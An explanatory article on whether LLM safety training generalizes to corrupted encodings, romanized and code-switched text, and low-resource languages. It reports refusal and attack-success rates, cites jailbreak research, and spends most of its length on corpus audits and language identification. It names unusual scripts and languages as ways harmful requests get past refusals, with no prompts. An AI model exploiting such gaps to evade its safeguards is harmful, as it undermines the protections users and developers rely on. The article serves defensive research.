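# How Safety Training Holds Up on Corrupted Text, Mixed Scripts and Low-Resource Languages

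## How text reaches a language model, and what safety training covers

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers first pretrain it to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it scraped from the web, and then train it further, in stages that shape how it answers people. Safety training is the part of this further training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

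Developers run safety training mostly on clean text in a few major languages. Pretraining data spans hundreds of languages and includes pages with damaged characters, pages labeled as the wrong language, and a good deal of informal writing. Speakers of Hindi and Arabic, for instance, often type in Latin letters instead of their language's usual script, or writing system, which is called romanization. Mixing two languages in one message is called code-switching. A model may therefore be able to follow a request written in a form that its safety training never included.

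Whether models also refuse such requests has to be tested, and refusal rates can differ widely. In *Recoverable but Unused*, Bin Safi (2026) gave ten open models the same 200 harmful requests in Arabic script and in Arabizi, the informal spelling of Arabic with Latin letters and digits. On average, the models refused 93.2% of the requests in Arabic script and 25.4% in Arabizi. A hidden shift is a change of this kind. It keeps a request's meaning but takes its written form outside what safety training covered, and tests on clean text do not reveal it.

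Research in this area often uses two measurements. The refusal rate is the share of requests a model declines. Careful studies report it separately for harmful and harmless requests, because a model that declined everything would otherwise look perfectly safe. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get past the model's safety training. Some studies count every request the model didn't refuse, while others count only those it answered harmfully.

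### Characters, bytes and mojibake

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode, the standard that nearly all current software follows, assigns each character a number called a code point. The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, a chapter of that standard, gives the number of available code points as 1,114,112. An encoding turns each code point into bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web, uses one to four bytes per character. Unaccented English letters, digits and common punctuation (the ASCII set) take one byte each. Arabic and Cyrillic letters take two, and Devanagari, Thai and most Chinese characters take three.

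The letter é has code point 233. Latin-1, an older encoding for Western European languages, uses one byte per character and stores é as the byte 233. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, explains in *What is a character encoding, and why should I care?* that the same byte stands for the Cyrillic letter щ in a related encoding, ISO 8859-5. Only context shows which letter the writer meant. UTF-8 stores é as two bytes, C3 and A9 in hexadecimal. A program that reads those bytes as Latin-1 displays Ã and ©, so "café" appears as "cafÃ©". Garbled text of this kind is called mojibake.

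The error can compound. If the program saves what it has just displayed, Ã and © become real characters in the file, and UTF-8 stores them as two bytes each (C3 83 C2 A9). Repeating the mistake turns those four bytes into eight. HCI Bibliography's *When Bad Things Happen to Good Characters* describes this progression and also the opposite mistake, in which software reads a lone Latin-1 é as UTF-8. The byte is usually invalid, so the software substitutes a replacement character, �. For a language model, the difference is that "Ã©" still contains the information needed to recover é, at least in principle, while � is the same whatever letter it replaced.

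When software reads UTF-8 text as Windows-1252, a close relative of Latin-1, the damage also varies by language. Plain English is unchanged because both encodings store its letters as the same single bytes. French loses its accented letters but stays mostly legible. Hindi loses all its Devanagari letters. UTF-8 stores the letter क as the three bytes E0 A4 95, which Windows-1252 displays as "à¤•", so a five-letter Hindi word can become fifteen Latin letters and symbols.

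Undamaged text can also be stored in different ways. W3C's *Character encodings* gives the example of the Vietnamese letter ề, which a file may store as a single Unicode code point or as a plain e followed by two combining accents. Both look the same on screen, but their bytes differ. Other text uses legacy encodings, which are fonts or encodings outside Unicode that assign their own meanings to character codes. Without the right font, such text looks like mojibake even though it was stored correctly. Scraped corpora contain damaged and nonstandard text of these kinds.

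### From bytes to tokens

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, and the language model works with one learned list of numbers per token rather than with letters. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) point out in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that by the time the model receives any data, the tokenizer has already determined how that data will appear.

Most tokenizers come from byte-pair encoding, a compression method from 1994. It finds the most frequent pair of neighboring symbols, replaces that pair everywhere with one new symbol, and repeats. *LLBPE* (2026), a paper on a faster implementation, works through the string aaabdaaabac. The most frequent pair, aa, becomes Z, which gives ZabdZabac. Then ab becomes Y, giving ZYdZYac, and ZY becomes X, giving XdXac. The procedure stops there because no pair occurs twice, and the string has gone from eleven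 symbols to five.

*Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted the method to language. The adapted version starts from single characters, makes a number of merges that the designer sets in advance, and keeps the merged symbols as a vocabulary. In the paper's small example, the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider" produce the units "low" and "er" (the latter only at the end of a word). The tokenizer can then handle "lower", which is not one of the four words, as "low" plus "er".

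Most current open models either run the merges on bytes or fall back to bytes for any character outside the vocabulary. They can therefore represent any text as a sequence of tokens, including rare scripts, misspellings and mojibake.

How useful that sequence is depends on frequency, because the merging procedure considers nothing else. Common English words end up as single tokens. Text that was scarce when the developers built the tokenizer stays in fragments, sometimes smaller than a letter. *Writing-System-Level Tokenizer Adaptation for Byte-Level BPE* (2026) gives a Ukrainian word in which the tokenizer of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, splits the letter ґ into two one-byte tokens. Frequent junk can also become a single token, and some vocabularies contain under-trained tokens, which the model rarely or never saw in training. Because é and "Ã©" are different bytes, they reach the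 model as different tokens, and any connection between them has to come from pretraining.

### Two stages of training

In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a passage, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually followed more probable. Nobody specifies which languages or spellings the model should learn. It can learn some romanized Hindi if the data contains enough of it, because predicting that text well requires some grasp of it.

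Safety training data takes more deliberate preparation than pretraining data. Developers collect harmful and harmless requests, along with answers that people or other models have written or ranked, and train the model further to make the preferred answers more likely. Each example requires a judgment about what a good answer would be, and a Yoruba example also requires a Yoruba speaker or a translation system. This is a large part of why the safety set is so much smaller and narrower than the pretraining set. It also tends to be cleaner, since an annotator typing a request in English has no reason to produce mojibake.

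Safety training on a narrow set of examples can also make a model safer on text outside that set, because the model does not hold a separate copy of its knowledge for each language. If a request in French and the same request in Thai produce similar internal states, training on the French one should change the answer to both. Some carry-over is expected, and the disagreement is over how far it goes.

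### Low-resource languages

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training. The usual measure is a language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages from which many developers draw pretraining text. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) sorted 23 languages by this share, using thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, and tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1) on harmful requests in each language.

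| Tier | Share of Common Crawl | Languages tested | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | above 1% | English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese | 87.9% |
| Medium-resource | 0.1% to 1% | Arabic, Korean, Thai, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi, Persian | 78.9% |
| Low-resource | below 0.1% | Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Yoruba | 43.9% |

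The models refused 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so they still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Refusal of harmful requests falls by only nine points between languages with web text on the scale of English and the middle row's languages, which have a small fraction of that. It then falls by 35 points between the middle row and the bottom one.

Aziz and colleagues use Common Crawl share as a stand-in for the real composition of pretraining data, which developers usually keep private. Developers may filter the archive heavily or add books and other sources. The shares themselves depend on automatic identification of each page's language, which makes mistakes. They also measure web text rather than speakers, so Swahili is in the lowest tier despite having tens of millions of speakers. A tier also doesn't cover every way of writing a language. Arabic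 counts as medium-resource, and refusal in Arabic script is high, but refusal in Arabizi may be different.

### The mismatched generalization hypothesis

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offers the leading explanation for these gaps. It proposed that safety training fails in two ways. The first is competing objectives, where the goal of being useful conflicts with safety goals. The second is mismatched generalization, where safety training does not generalize to a domain in which the model has capabilities. Pretraining data is larger and more varied than safety data, so models can handle inputs that safety training never covered.

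Wei and colleagues used these two ideas to design new attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, both long since superseded, and the attacks succeeded on every request in one collection of unsafe prompts. This is good evidence that the predicted kinds of weakness existed, but it does not establish why any particular request in Khmer or mojibake gets past safety training. Wei and colleagues also argued that scale alone would not solve the problem, and called for safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect.

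Applied to corrupted text, mixed scripts and low-resource languages, the hypothesis is a chain of three claims:

1. The noise is in the pretraining data.
2. The model can read it, in the sense of recovering what a request in that form means.
3. Safety training does not cover it.

A model might work out a regular spelling scheme from its rules, even with few or no examples of it in the training data. Showing that a corpus lacks some kind of text therefore would not prove that the model cannot read it.

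In some cases, the most obvious failure is that the model can't read the input. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that Qwen3 32B's comprehension rate fell from 0.99 in English to 0.08 in Yoruba, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate in Yoruba was 0.92. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) asked models to write English summaries of requests. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters understood 10.0% of the requests in Igbo, 27.1% in Lao and 48.4% in Haitian Creole. "Low-resource" therefore covers both languages that a given model reads tolerably and languages it can hardly read, and mismatched generalization can explain failures only in the first group.

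### Rival explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is that the model does not understand the request, so its safety training is not triggered. Aziz and colleagues argue for another explanation, that the model detects that the request is harmful but does not refuse it. The test may also overcount successful attacks by including every answer that is not a refusal.

Measuring attack success by refusals alone can greatly overstate it. In Bin Safi's Arabizi results, counting every response that wasn't a refusal as a success would give a rate of about 75%. But only 5.0% of all responses addressed the request at all, while 64.2% were off-topic, meaning they coherently answered something else. Bin Safi concludes that the models can often recover the meaning of a romanized request when asked for it directly, but fail to use that meaning when they simply respond to the request.

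The explanation that the model detects harm but does not act on it conflicts less with the hypothesis that safety training fails to generalize than the other two explanations do. Safety training may have tied refusal to the internal signals that clean English or German text produces, and the weaker signals from Sinhala may not trigger it. That would still be a failure to generalize. This explanation rules out only the version of the hypothesis in which the model does not detect that the Sinhala request is harmful.

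The disagreement has practical consequences. If safety training is missing in a script, more safety training in that script should help. Bin Safi argues that such training does nothing if the model cannot read the script, and that benchmarks that count only refusals misclassify incomprehension as unsafe compliance. If the model already detects the harm, a small adjustment to the existing model might be enough.

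### Which evidence bears on which claim

Audits of public scraped corpora can count damaged or mislabeled pages, which gives some evidence that pretraining data contains such noise, but they cannot show how many of those pages passed a particular developer's filters. Tokenizers provide indirect evidence about data that developers keep private. A merge exists because its pair was frequent in the text used to build the tokenizer, so a token for a mojibake string indicates that the text contained mojibake. A tokenizer can also be inspected to see how finely it splits a given script. Finer splitting makes the script harder for a model to read, but not impossible.

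Comprehension tests directly measure whether a model can read a text. The cleanest designs, such as Bin Safi's multiple-choice test, avoid open-ended answers so that a refusal isn't mistaken for evidence that the model did or didn't understand. Their weakness is that a model may understand a text when asked about it directly but not in ordinary use.

The claim that safety training does not cover such input is the hardest to check, because developers rarely publish their safety data. Researchers infer it, usually from refusal tests, but a low refusal rate alone fits this explanation and every alternative equally well. The rate becomes informative when the same study also reports how often the model refused harmless requests, how well it understood the input, and what it produced instead of a refusal.

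Studies of activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text, can distinguish a failure to detect harm from a failure to act on it. They look for a harmfulness direction, a line in the space of activations along which harmful and harmless requests separate, and a refusal direction, which reduces refusals when removed and produces them when added. If a model answers a request that falls on the harmful side, a complete failure to detect harm is an unlikely explanation. However, the separation alone does not prove that the model uses the difference.

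Repair experiments, which try to restore refusal, come closest to a causal test of why it failed. If the model refuses again once it decodes the request into its usual script, with no new training, then its safety behavior was intact and the problem was in working out what the request meant. If it refuses again after training on safety examples in a missing language, such as Yoruba, that suggests safety training hadn't covered the language. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the new examples also teach the model some Yoruba.

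## What audits find in scraped text for low-resource languages

To build a training corpus from the web, developers download pages, extract the text, and run a language identifier, a small program that labels each page or line with a language. They then filter out near-duplicates and text that looks low-quality, and store the rest as one subcorpus per language. Nobody reads most of this text, but in an audit, people read a sample and record what it contains. Audits provide the most direct evidence for the first claim in the mismatched generalization hypothesis, that models' training data contains noisy text.

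### How an audit works

*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) examined 205 subcorpora from five public datasets, and most later audits follow its method. Three datasets (CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix) pair sentences with their translations, mostly with English on one side. The other two (OSCAR and mC4) contain monolingual text, sorted by language.

The team drew 100 random lines from each subcorpus, or all of them if there were fewer, and one of 51 volunteers sorted each line into a category. A correct line could be an ordinary sentence, a short phrase, or boilerplate such as a reference number with its caption. The remaining lines were in the wrong language or were not language at all (such as product codes or strings of replacement characters). Paired datasets also had a category for mistranslations.

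Many volunteers didn't speak the language they were checking and used dictionaries and web searches. Checking 100 lines this way could take two hours. On a subset of CCAligned, their judgments of whether lines were correct matched those of proficient speakers 79% of the time. Kreutzer and colleagues wanted an upper bound on quality, so they told annotators to be forgiving.

Of the 205 samples, 15 contained no correct sentences, and 87 were less than half correct. A sample of 100 sentences is small but enough to tell a good corpus from a useless one. A corpus that is 3% correct would still produce a sample with no correct sentences about one time in twenty.

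### Averages by language and by volume

Kreutzer and colleagues averaged their results both by language, which gives every language equal weight, and by volume, which weights each language by its number of sentences in the dataset.

| Dataset | Languages audited | Correct, by language | Correct, by volume | Wrong language, by language | Not language, by language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 29% | 54% | 9% | 31% |
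| ParaCrawl | 21 | 76% | 83% | 3% | 1% |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 24% | 51% | 6% | 2% |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87% | 99% | 6% | 7% |
| mC4 | 48 | 72% | 93% | 16% | 11% |

A corpus with 900 correct lines of English and 100 junk lines labeled Lingala would be 90% correct by volume but 50% correct by language. Real datasets are similarly lopsided. English makes up 43% of the sentences in OSCAR and 36% in mC4, and more than 63% of mC4's sentences are in one of eight large European languages whose text is nearly perfect. Developers had mostly tested these datasets on large languages, which helps explain why the problems went unnoticed.

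The volume average is closer to what a model reads if its developer trains it on the whole dataset unchanged. For judging what the model can learn about Lingala, the Lingala sample matters and the volume average is almost irrelevant. Neither average is an estimate for all the languages in a dataset, because the team chose the smallest ones and others for which it could find speakers.

"Incorrect" also covers different kinds of error. In CCAligned, a further 29% of lines were mistranslations in which both sides were in the right language, so about 59% of the lines were real text in the labelled languages. Bad translations are poor training data for a translation system, but a model that only learns to continue text can still learn some of the language from them. The mC4 figures for wrong language and non-language are more informative for pretraining, and they are high enough to be a concern.

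Romanized subcorpora were among the worst. CCAligned's Urdu sample was 100% correct, but its romanized Urdu sample was only 0.5% correct. Text labeled as romanized Japanese in mC4 included Spanish, French, English and Portuguese. A dataset can list a romanized language yet contain almost no romanized text under that label. The crawl may still contain real romanized Urdu under another label or none, but an audit that samples by label would miss it.

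### Audits of newer corpora

These datasets are now several years old. In *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (a Lombard proverb similar in meaning to "garbage in, garbage out"), Signoroni and Rychlý (2026) applied the same method to newer corpora of Lombard. The language has about 3.5 million speakers in northern Italy and southern Switzerland. One native speaker judged 100 examples from each corpus.

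| Corpus | Entries labeled Lombard | Usable | Boilerplate | Wrong language, not language, or mistranslated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB (paired with English) | 8,725,803 | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| CulturaX | 4,793 | 7% | 93% | 0% |
| HPLT 3.0 | 1,608,399 | 12% | 1% | 87% |
| Glot500 | 342,156 | 45% | 23% | 32% |

Signoroni and Rychlý did not count boilerplate as usable, whereas the earlier audit by Kreutzer and colleagues counted it as correct. The difference matters most for CulturaX, where nearly all the boilerplate came from bot-written Wikipedia stubs about towns and railway stations. All the audited CulturaX text was in Lombard, so it would have scored 100% under the earlier rule. In HPLT 3.0, the main problem was text in neighboring languages, including Romansh, Ladin and Piedmontese. Small collections that people had translated or checked by hand were 72% to 100% usable.

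A corpus with a low percentage of real Lombard can still contain a lot of it. About 190,000 of HPLT 3.0's Lombard entries (12%) are really Lombard, compared with about 150,000 of Glot500's (45%). These figures are rough because they come from samples of 100 (the 12% could easily be 7% or 20%), but a model trained on HPLT 3.0 might see just as much real Lombard as one trained on Glot500, along with a great deal of text that isn't Lombard.

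The same corpus can be clean in one language and nearly unusable in another. For *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) had fluent speakers inspect samples in 23 languages, averaging 348 documents each. For most languages, including Czech, Hindi and Japanese, no more than a few percent of documents were in the wrong language. The rate was between 4% and 11% for Yoruba, between 19% and 31% for Asturian (where the misidentified text was mostly Spanish), and between 66% and 75% for Bosnian. The Bosnian errors are fairly harmless, since most of those documents were in Serbian, which Bosnian speakers can read.

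*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) used an automatic measure to check many more languages. Its 20-terabyte corpus covers 1,868 combinations of language and script. For each language, the team listed words that occur often in it and rarely elsewhere, then calculated the share of 10,000 random documents that contained none of them. This share, which they called contamination, was above 10% for about a third of 1,900 languages and very low for most of the others.

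The measure is a proxy and can err both ways. Nigerian Pidgin shares most of its vocabulary with English, so its word list was so short that genuine Pidgin documents failed the test. An English page passes if it includes even one listed word. Penedo and colleagues also measured before their last filtering step, which removed failing documents from the contaminated languages unless the web address suggested they were in the right language. The one-third figure therefore describes text that had passed language identification and ordinary quality filters, and the released corpus is cleaner.

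Native speakers then labeled 2,000 documents in each of three languages to test that last step. The step raised the share of documents that were actually in Bavarian from 69% to 95%. For Gilaki, an Iranian language, the share rose from 2% to 27%, and for Moroccan Arabic only from 1.8% to 4.1%. The team attributed the Moroccan Arabic result to a language identifier whose training data represented that variety poorly.

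Clean text can also come from a narrow range of sources. In 70% of FineWeb2's subcorpora, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A model that learned a language mostly from scripture might understand a casually worded request much less well than a verse.

Mislabeling is a minor problem for a language with more text. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) gave a language model search and counting tools to look for systematic defects in the 26.5 million Slovak documents of FineWeb2. The model wrote each suspected defect as a rule that could run over the whole corpus, and a native speaker labeled samples without knowing which rule had selected them. The labels supported six of seven findings. The model's rule flagged 0.12% of the corpus as Czech documents labeled as Slovak and 0.17% as documents mixing the two languages.

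The largest defect was a machine-generated content farm. The rule for it matched 1,408,437 documents, or 5.32% of the corpus, and the speaker judged 14 of 19 sampled documents defective. The farm had passed every filter, and deduplication had not caught it. Because the text was in Slovak, its average language score was 0.98, so checking whether pages are in the right language would not expose a problem like this. The agent was not essential to finding the farm, since three of four simpler methods, in which the same model read a fixed sample of 300 documents, also proposed it as a defect. The best of those methods produced more confirmed rules than any single agent run, at under half the cost.

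### Why language identification fails on rare languages

Fast language identifiers compare the frequencies of short letter sequences in a text with those in training text for each language. This works very well on clean sentences. Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020), in *Language ID in the Wild*, trained such identifiers on up to 1,629 languages and got a median F1 score of about 98% on held-out text. (F1 combines precision, the share of text labelled as a language that is in that language, with recall, the share of text in that language that gets the label.) But when the team crawled the web with an identifier of comparable quality and asked people to check the results for a set of mostly low-resource languages, a median of 5.5% of the sentences were in the labelled language.

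Some of the errors came from coincidences of spelling. Half of the supposed Oromo corpus consisted of English sentences that used the word "essay" at least three times, because "ess", "essa" and several other fragments of the word are among the most common letter sequences in Oromo. Most of the "Chechen" corpus was Russian with a space between every two letters. Other subcorpora were filled with web addresses, broken code or badly encoded PDFs, and the type of junk varied by language.

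Other errors came from related languages. If a rare language resembles a common one, as Nigerian Pidgin resembles English, mislabeling even a small share of the common language's text adds a lot of it to the rare language's corpus. An identifier can also label a language it was never trained on as the most similar one it was trained on. Most of the Uyghur crawl was Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic script, but the identifier had been trained on those languages only in Cyrillic. Kreutzer and colleagues found the same problem in mC4, where much of the Shona was Kinyarwanda and, more strangely, much of the Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana.

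A unique script does not guarantee a clean corpus. Divehi, the language of the Maldives, produced one right away, but Cherokee did not, because people decorate English text with Cherokee letters that resemble Latin ones.

Errors can also spread from one stage of a pipeline to the next. In FineWeb2, language identification labeled two terabytes of text as Dagbani, a Ghanaian language with around a million native speakers. Most of it was English and German. A later filter should have removed it by requiring common Dagbani words, but the filter's word list included English words because the developers had drawn it from the Dagbani Wikipedia, where many articles are untranslated copies of English ones. With a corrected list, the filter removed over 99% of the text.

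### The base-rate problem

Even without these accidents, datasets for low-resource languages would contain many mislabeled pages because the languages are rare. Suppose a crawl has one billion pages, of which 0.01%, or 100,000, are in one low-resource language. If the language identifier finds 95% of those pages and wrongly gives the label to 0.1% of all other pages, the dataset for that language will have 95,000 correct pages and about one million wrong ones.

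- Correctly labeled pages: 95% of 100,000, or 95,000.
- Wrongly labeled pages: 0.1% of 999,900,000, or 999,900.
- Precision: 95,000 out of 1,094,900, or 8.7%.

More than nine in ten pages in the resulting corpus are in other languages, even though the identifier mislabels only one in a thousand such pages. On a test set with half its pages in the target language, the same identifier would have a precision of 99.9%. Caswell and colleagues give the general formula for precision as xr / (xr + (1 − x)f), where x is the language's true share of the web, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate. To reach 90% precision in this example, f would have to fall to about 0.001%, or one page in 95,000.

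A false-positive rate of 0.1% is realistic. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) measured average rates between 0.1% and 1.4% for seven language identifiers on 76 languages they all cover. GlotLID, which FineWeb2 uses, had the lowest rate, and CLD3, which produced the labels in mC4, had the highest. At 1.4%, precision in the example drops below 1%. These rates are averages over test sets, though. For a rare language, what matters is how often the identifier mistakes English, Russian or another very common language for it, and that rate can be much higher or lower.

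Labeling errors can also distort measures of a language's resource level. Counting labels in the invented crawl would put the language at 0.11% of the web, which is eleven times its true share and above the 0.1% line that Aziz and colleagues drew between low-resource and medium-resource languages. Caswell and colleagues warned that published statistics on the web's languages probably contain such errors. These errors would make the relationship between resource level and refusal harder to see, but they could hardly produce a 35-point drop between tiers.

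CommonLID is a test set of lines from web crawls in 109 language varieties. Native speakers and other volunteers labeled the lines, and the team ran eight language identifiers on them. For the languages it covers, GlotLID had an average F1 score of 96.5 on FLORES+, a set of professionally translated sentences, and 68.6 on CommonLID. Part of that gap may come from the choice of languages, since the FLORES+ average is over 204 languages and the CommonLID average is over 96. But no identifier averaged above 80 on CommonLID, even when the team counted only the languages that identifier covers.

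The true figure for the web could be worse. Volunteers could not search billions of pages for rare languages, so Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used existing language identifiers and an existing corpus to choose which text to show them. Text that those tools never recognize had little chance of being included in the test.

### What careful filtering achieves

In *GlotCC*, Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze (2024) provide the strongest evidence that a scraped corpus can be clean. They built a corpus of more than 1,000 languages with a version of GlotLID that has over 2,000 labels, including some for unsupported scripts and garbled text, so that junk would not have to be labelled as a rare language. They also discarded documents in which most lines did not match the document's label. When they checked up to 20 pages in each of 653 languages, the share of text in the labelled language had a median of 100%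 and a mean of 93% across languages.

This was a self-audit and was lenient in some respects. The team often had no speaker of the language, so they looked for clues such as the web address, a language code in the page or a contact address. They left out languages they could not determine, which may well have been the worst cases. They also checked only whether text was in the right language, so a subcorpus of bot-written stubs could score 100%.

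Still, the result is consistent with FineWeb2's contamination figures. A median can be 100% even if a third of languages have serious problems, and FineWeb2 also found little contamination in most languages. Bad text is concentrated in particular low-resource languages, often ones with a widely spoken relative or a language identifier trained on poor examples, and someone has to inspect each subcorpus to know which are affected.

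Filtering can discard good text and leave little data. Half of GlotCC's subcorpora contain 14 documents or fewer. Kreutzer and colleagues used a stronger language identifier to filter the bad parts of CCAligned, which raised the median share of correct text from 13.8% to 43.9% but lost 77.5% of the good sentences. Caswell and colleagues reported a much better result, an increase from 5.5% to 71.2% with almost no loss. However, they measured the loss on clean test sentences, and a filter is more likely to wrongly reject real web text in a rare language.

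Filtering also matters for safety because it removes mixed-language text that people wrote on purpose, along with machine-produced noise. Kargaran and colleagues note that their consistency checks leave the corpus more monolingual, with less code-switching than the web has. A model trained on data cleaned this way is less familiar with mixed-language writing, and perhaps worse at reading it.

### From public corpora to trained models

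A few models are known to have been trained on audited corpora. Google trained its multilingual model mT5 on mC4, so mT5's training data included the mislabeled Shona and Hawaiian. Developers of current commercial models start from the same web and face the same base rates, so some of this noise probably reaches their models too. Audits can't be used to estimate how much, because these developers keep their training mixtures private.

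It is also unclear how much a wrong label matters once training begins. A page of Kinyarwanda filed under Shona can still teach a model Kinyarwanda, because predicting text does not require the label. Wrong labels do harm when developers rely on them to make decisions. If most of a Shona subcorpus is actually Kinyarwanda and a developer repeats it to make up for its small size, the model gets extra Kinyarwanda and very little extra Shona.

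There is some evidence that these defects affect what models can do. Kreutzer and colleagues compared their audit scores with the translation quality of a model trained on similar data, for 21 languages. Translation quality correlated with data quality at 0.44, with data quantity at 0.66, and with the product of the two at 0.73. In a more controlled test, Penedo and colleagues trained small Swahili models that differed only in how confident the language identifier had to be before a document counted as Swahili. Discarding 64% of the documents raised the average benchmark score from 8.8% to 10.9%.

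Both results concern ability, and none of these audits tested whether a model refuses harmful requests. Dirtier training text could raise or lower refusal rates. A model that learned little Shona may fail to recognize a harmful request in it, but it may also be unable to give a useful answer. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to pretrain one model on a cleaner version of a low-resource text and another on a dirtier version, give both the same safety training, and compare how often they refuse.

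## Corrupted encodings and inconsistent spelling in scraped text

In their Lombard audit, Signoroni and Rychlý give "Ïå÷ü 50õ50 ñì, èç 10 - ìì ëèñòà" as an example of a line that is not language at all. The line is Russian. It started out as "Печь 50х50 см, из 10 - мм листа", which describes a 50-by-50-centimeter stove made from 10-millimeter sheet. Some program stored it in Windows-1251, an older encoding that uses one byte per Cyrillic letter, and a later program read the bytes as Windows-1252, which uses the same values for Western European characters. The first word, печь ("stove"), takes four bytes:

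| Byte | CF | E5 | F7 | FC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read as Windows-1251 | П | е | ч | ь |
| Read as Windows-1252 | Ï | å | ÷ | ü |

Digits, spaces and punctuation were not damaged because the two encodings use the same bytes for them. In UTF-8, Ï is C3 8F and П is D0 9F, so once software had saved the misread text, the damaged and correct versions of the word shared no bytes.

Even so, the line has lost no information. Every letter has its own fixed replacement (П always becomes Ï), so a person or program with the right table can reverse the damage. An audit that labels such lines "not language" therefore overstates how much of a corpus is meaningless, although decoding this line would not make it any more useful for learning Lombard.

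### Reversible and irreversible errors

Mojibake from misread UTF-8 is usually reversible. The code for the Urdu news recommendation system described in *ULTRA* (2026) looks for character patterns typical of the error, converts the affected text from Latin-1 to UTF-8, and checks that the result falls within the Unicode ranges for Urdu.

Replacement characters (�) are worse, because the original byte is gone. French text with a few � in place of accented letters is still easy to read. But if a program had read the Windows-1251 stove line as UTF-8, nearly all its letters would have become �, leaving little more than the numbers. Kargaran and colleagues found enough pages full of � to give them a separate label in GlotLID, their language identifier.

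### Legacy encodings and fonts

Burmese is the best-known case of a language with much of its text in a legacy encoding. Unicode added the script in 1999, but Windows could not display a Unicode Burmese font until 2005 (Htet and Dras, *Myanmar XNLI*, 2025). In the meantime, many people adopted Zawgyi, a font with its own encoding, and Burmese internet users split between Zawgyi and Unicode. Zawgyi uses Burmese code points but gives some of them different meanings, so a filter that only checks the script accepts Zawgyi text. Facebook's automatic converter and an open-source detection library have since helped unite users on Unicode. Htet and Dras warn that older Zawgyi text may remain in raw web datasets, but they do not estimate how much.

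Other fonts reuse ordinary English letters and digits to display different characters. *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages*, a 2022 Google paper by Bapna, Caswell and colleagues, gives an example from Ewe, a language of Ghana and Togo. Someone types "172is4wo" and a special font displays it as a normal Ewe word, but a crawler collects only the typed characters.

The Google team found non-Unicode fonts for Ewe, Kashmiri, Meiteilon, Mooré, Navajo and Tamazight, usually in files from professional translators. They thought a "large, hidden portion of data" probably exists in such fonts for some languages. It would be hidden because a language identifier trained on Unicode Ewe is unlikely to label "172is4wo" as Ewe and may label it as another language. In the earlier Google crawl by Caswell and colleagues, misrendered non-Unicode text made up most of what the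 identifier had labeled as Aymara and Turkmen.

### Look-alike letters

Chechen and several other languages of the Caucasus use a letter called the palochka, which looks like a capital I and is missing from many keyboards, so people type a similar character instead. In the Chechen web text that Bapna and colleagues collected, the Latin capital I appeared in 33.6% of the data, the digit 1 in 30.4%, and the real palochka in 3.8%. Similarly, in the data for Chuvash, a Turkic language of Russia, the Latin letter ă appeared in 52.4% and the correct Cyrillic letter, which looks identical, in 9.4%.

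The correct spelling can therefore be the unfamiliar one. Caswell and colleagues asked Chechen speakers to write sentences for training their language identifier, and those sentences used the digit 1 in place of the proper letter. They warned that the identifier might do poorly on Chechen text that used that letter.

### Missing and inconsistent diacritics

Yoruba, which has over 40 million speakers, writes tone with accents above vowels and puts a dot below some letters. Unlike the Vietnamese ề, the Yoruba ọ́ has no single code point, so software has to build the letter from parts, and there are four ways to do it:

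- o, then a combining dot, then a combining accent
- o, then the accent, then the dot
- the ready-made letter ọ, then the accent
- the ready-made letter ó, then the dot

Unicode normalization converts equivalent sequences like these to one form, so programs treat them as the same text. NFC, the most common form on the web, joins letters and marks wherever it has a single code point for the combination. It turns all four sequences above into ọ followed by an accent.

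Túbòsún argues in *Yorùbá in Unicode* (2026) that the missing code points can cause marks in Yoruba text to shift to the wrong letter or turn into boxes when a document moves between programs. Túbòsún asks the Unicode Consortium to add four new letters. But Unicode has frozen the NFC table so that old text stays valid, and under the current rules NFC would split any new letter back into its parts.

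Normalization cannot repair text in which someone used the wrong mark. Túbòsún found British Library catalogue records that used a cedilla, a short vertical line or an ogonek (the hook in the Polish letter ę) in place of the Yoruba dot. The cataloguing software did not support Yoruba's combinations of marks, so staff chose whatever looked closest. A reader who searches for the correct spelling will not find those records.

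Many people leave the marks out. Túbòsún found at least 55 English meanings for the unmarked sentence "Baba mi ni oko nla", among them "Father moved inside the big farm" and "My bronze is a big car". A reader would need context to rule out most of these. Others improvise a phonetic spelling, such as "Horlawlahday" for the name Olóládé on Facebook. Túbòsún doesn't say how common either habit is, and considers it hard to measure how much technical problems have encouraged people to drop the marks.

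Gorman and Pinter (2024), in *Døñ't Tòuch Mý Dïąçrıtīcs*, measured how inconsistent encoding can affect a parser, a program that works out how the words of a sentence depend on each other. A standard collection of parsed Hindi sentences encodes the last letter of the word for "flood" in two ways, as a single code point and as a letter plus a combining dot. The researchers trained the same parser on the original text and on a normalized copy. Normalization raised the share of words analyzed correctly from 87.09% to 87.38%.

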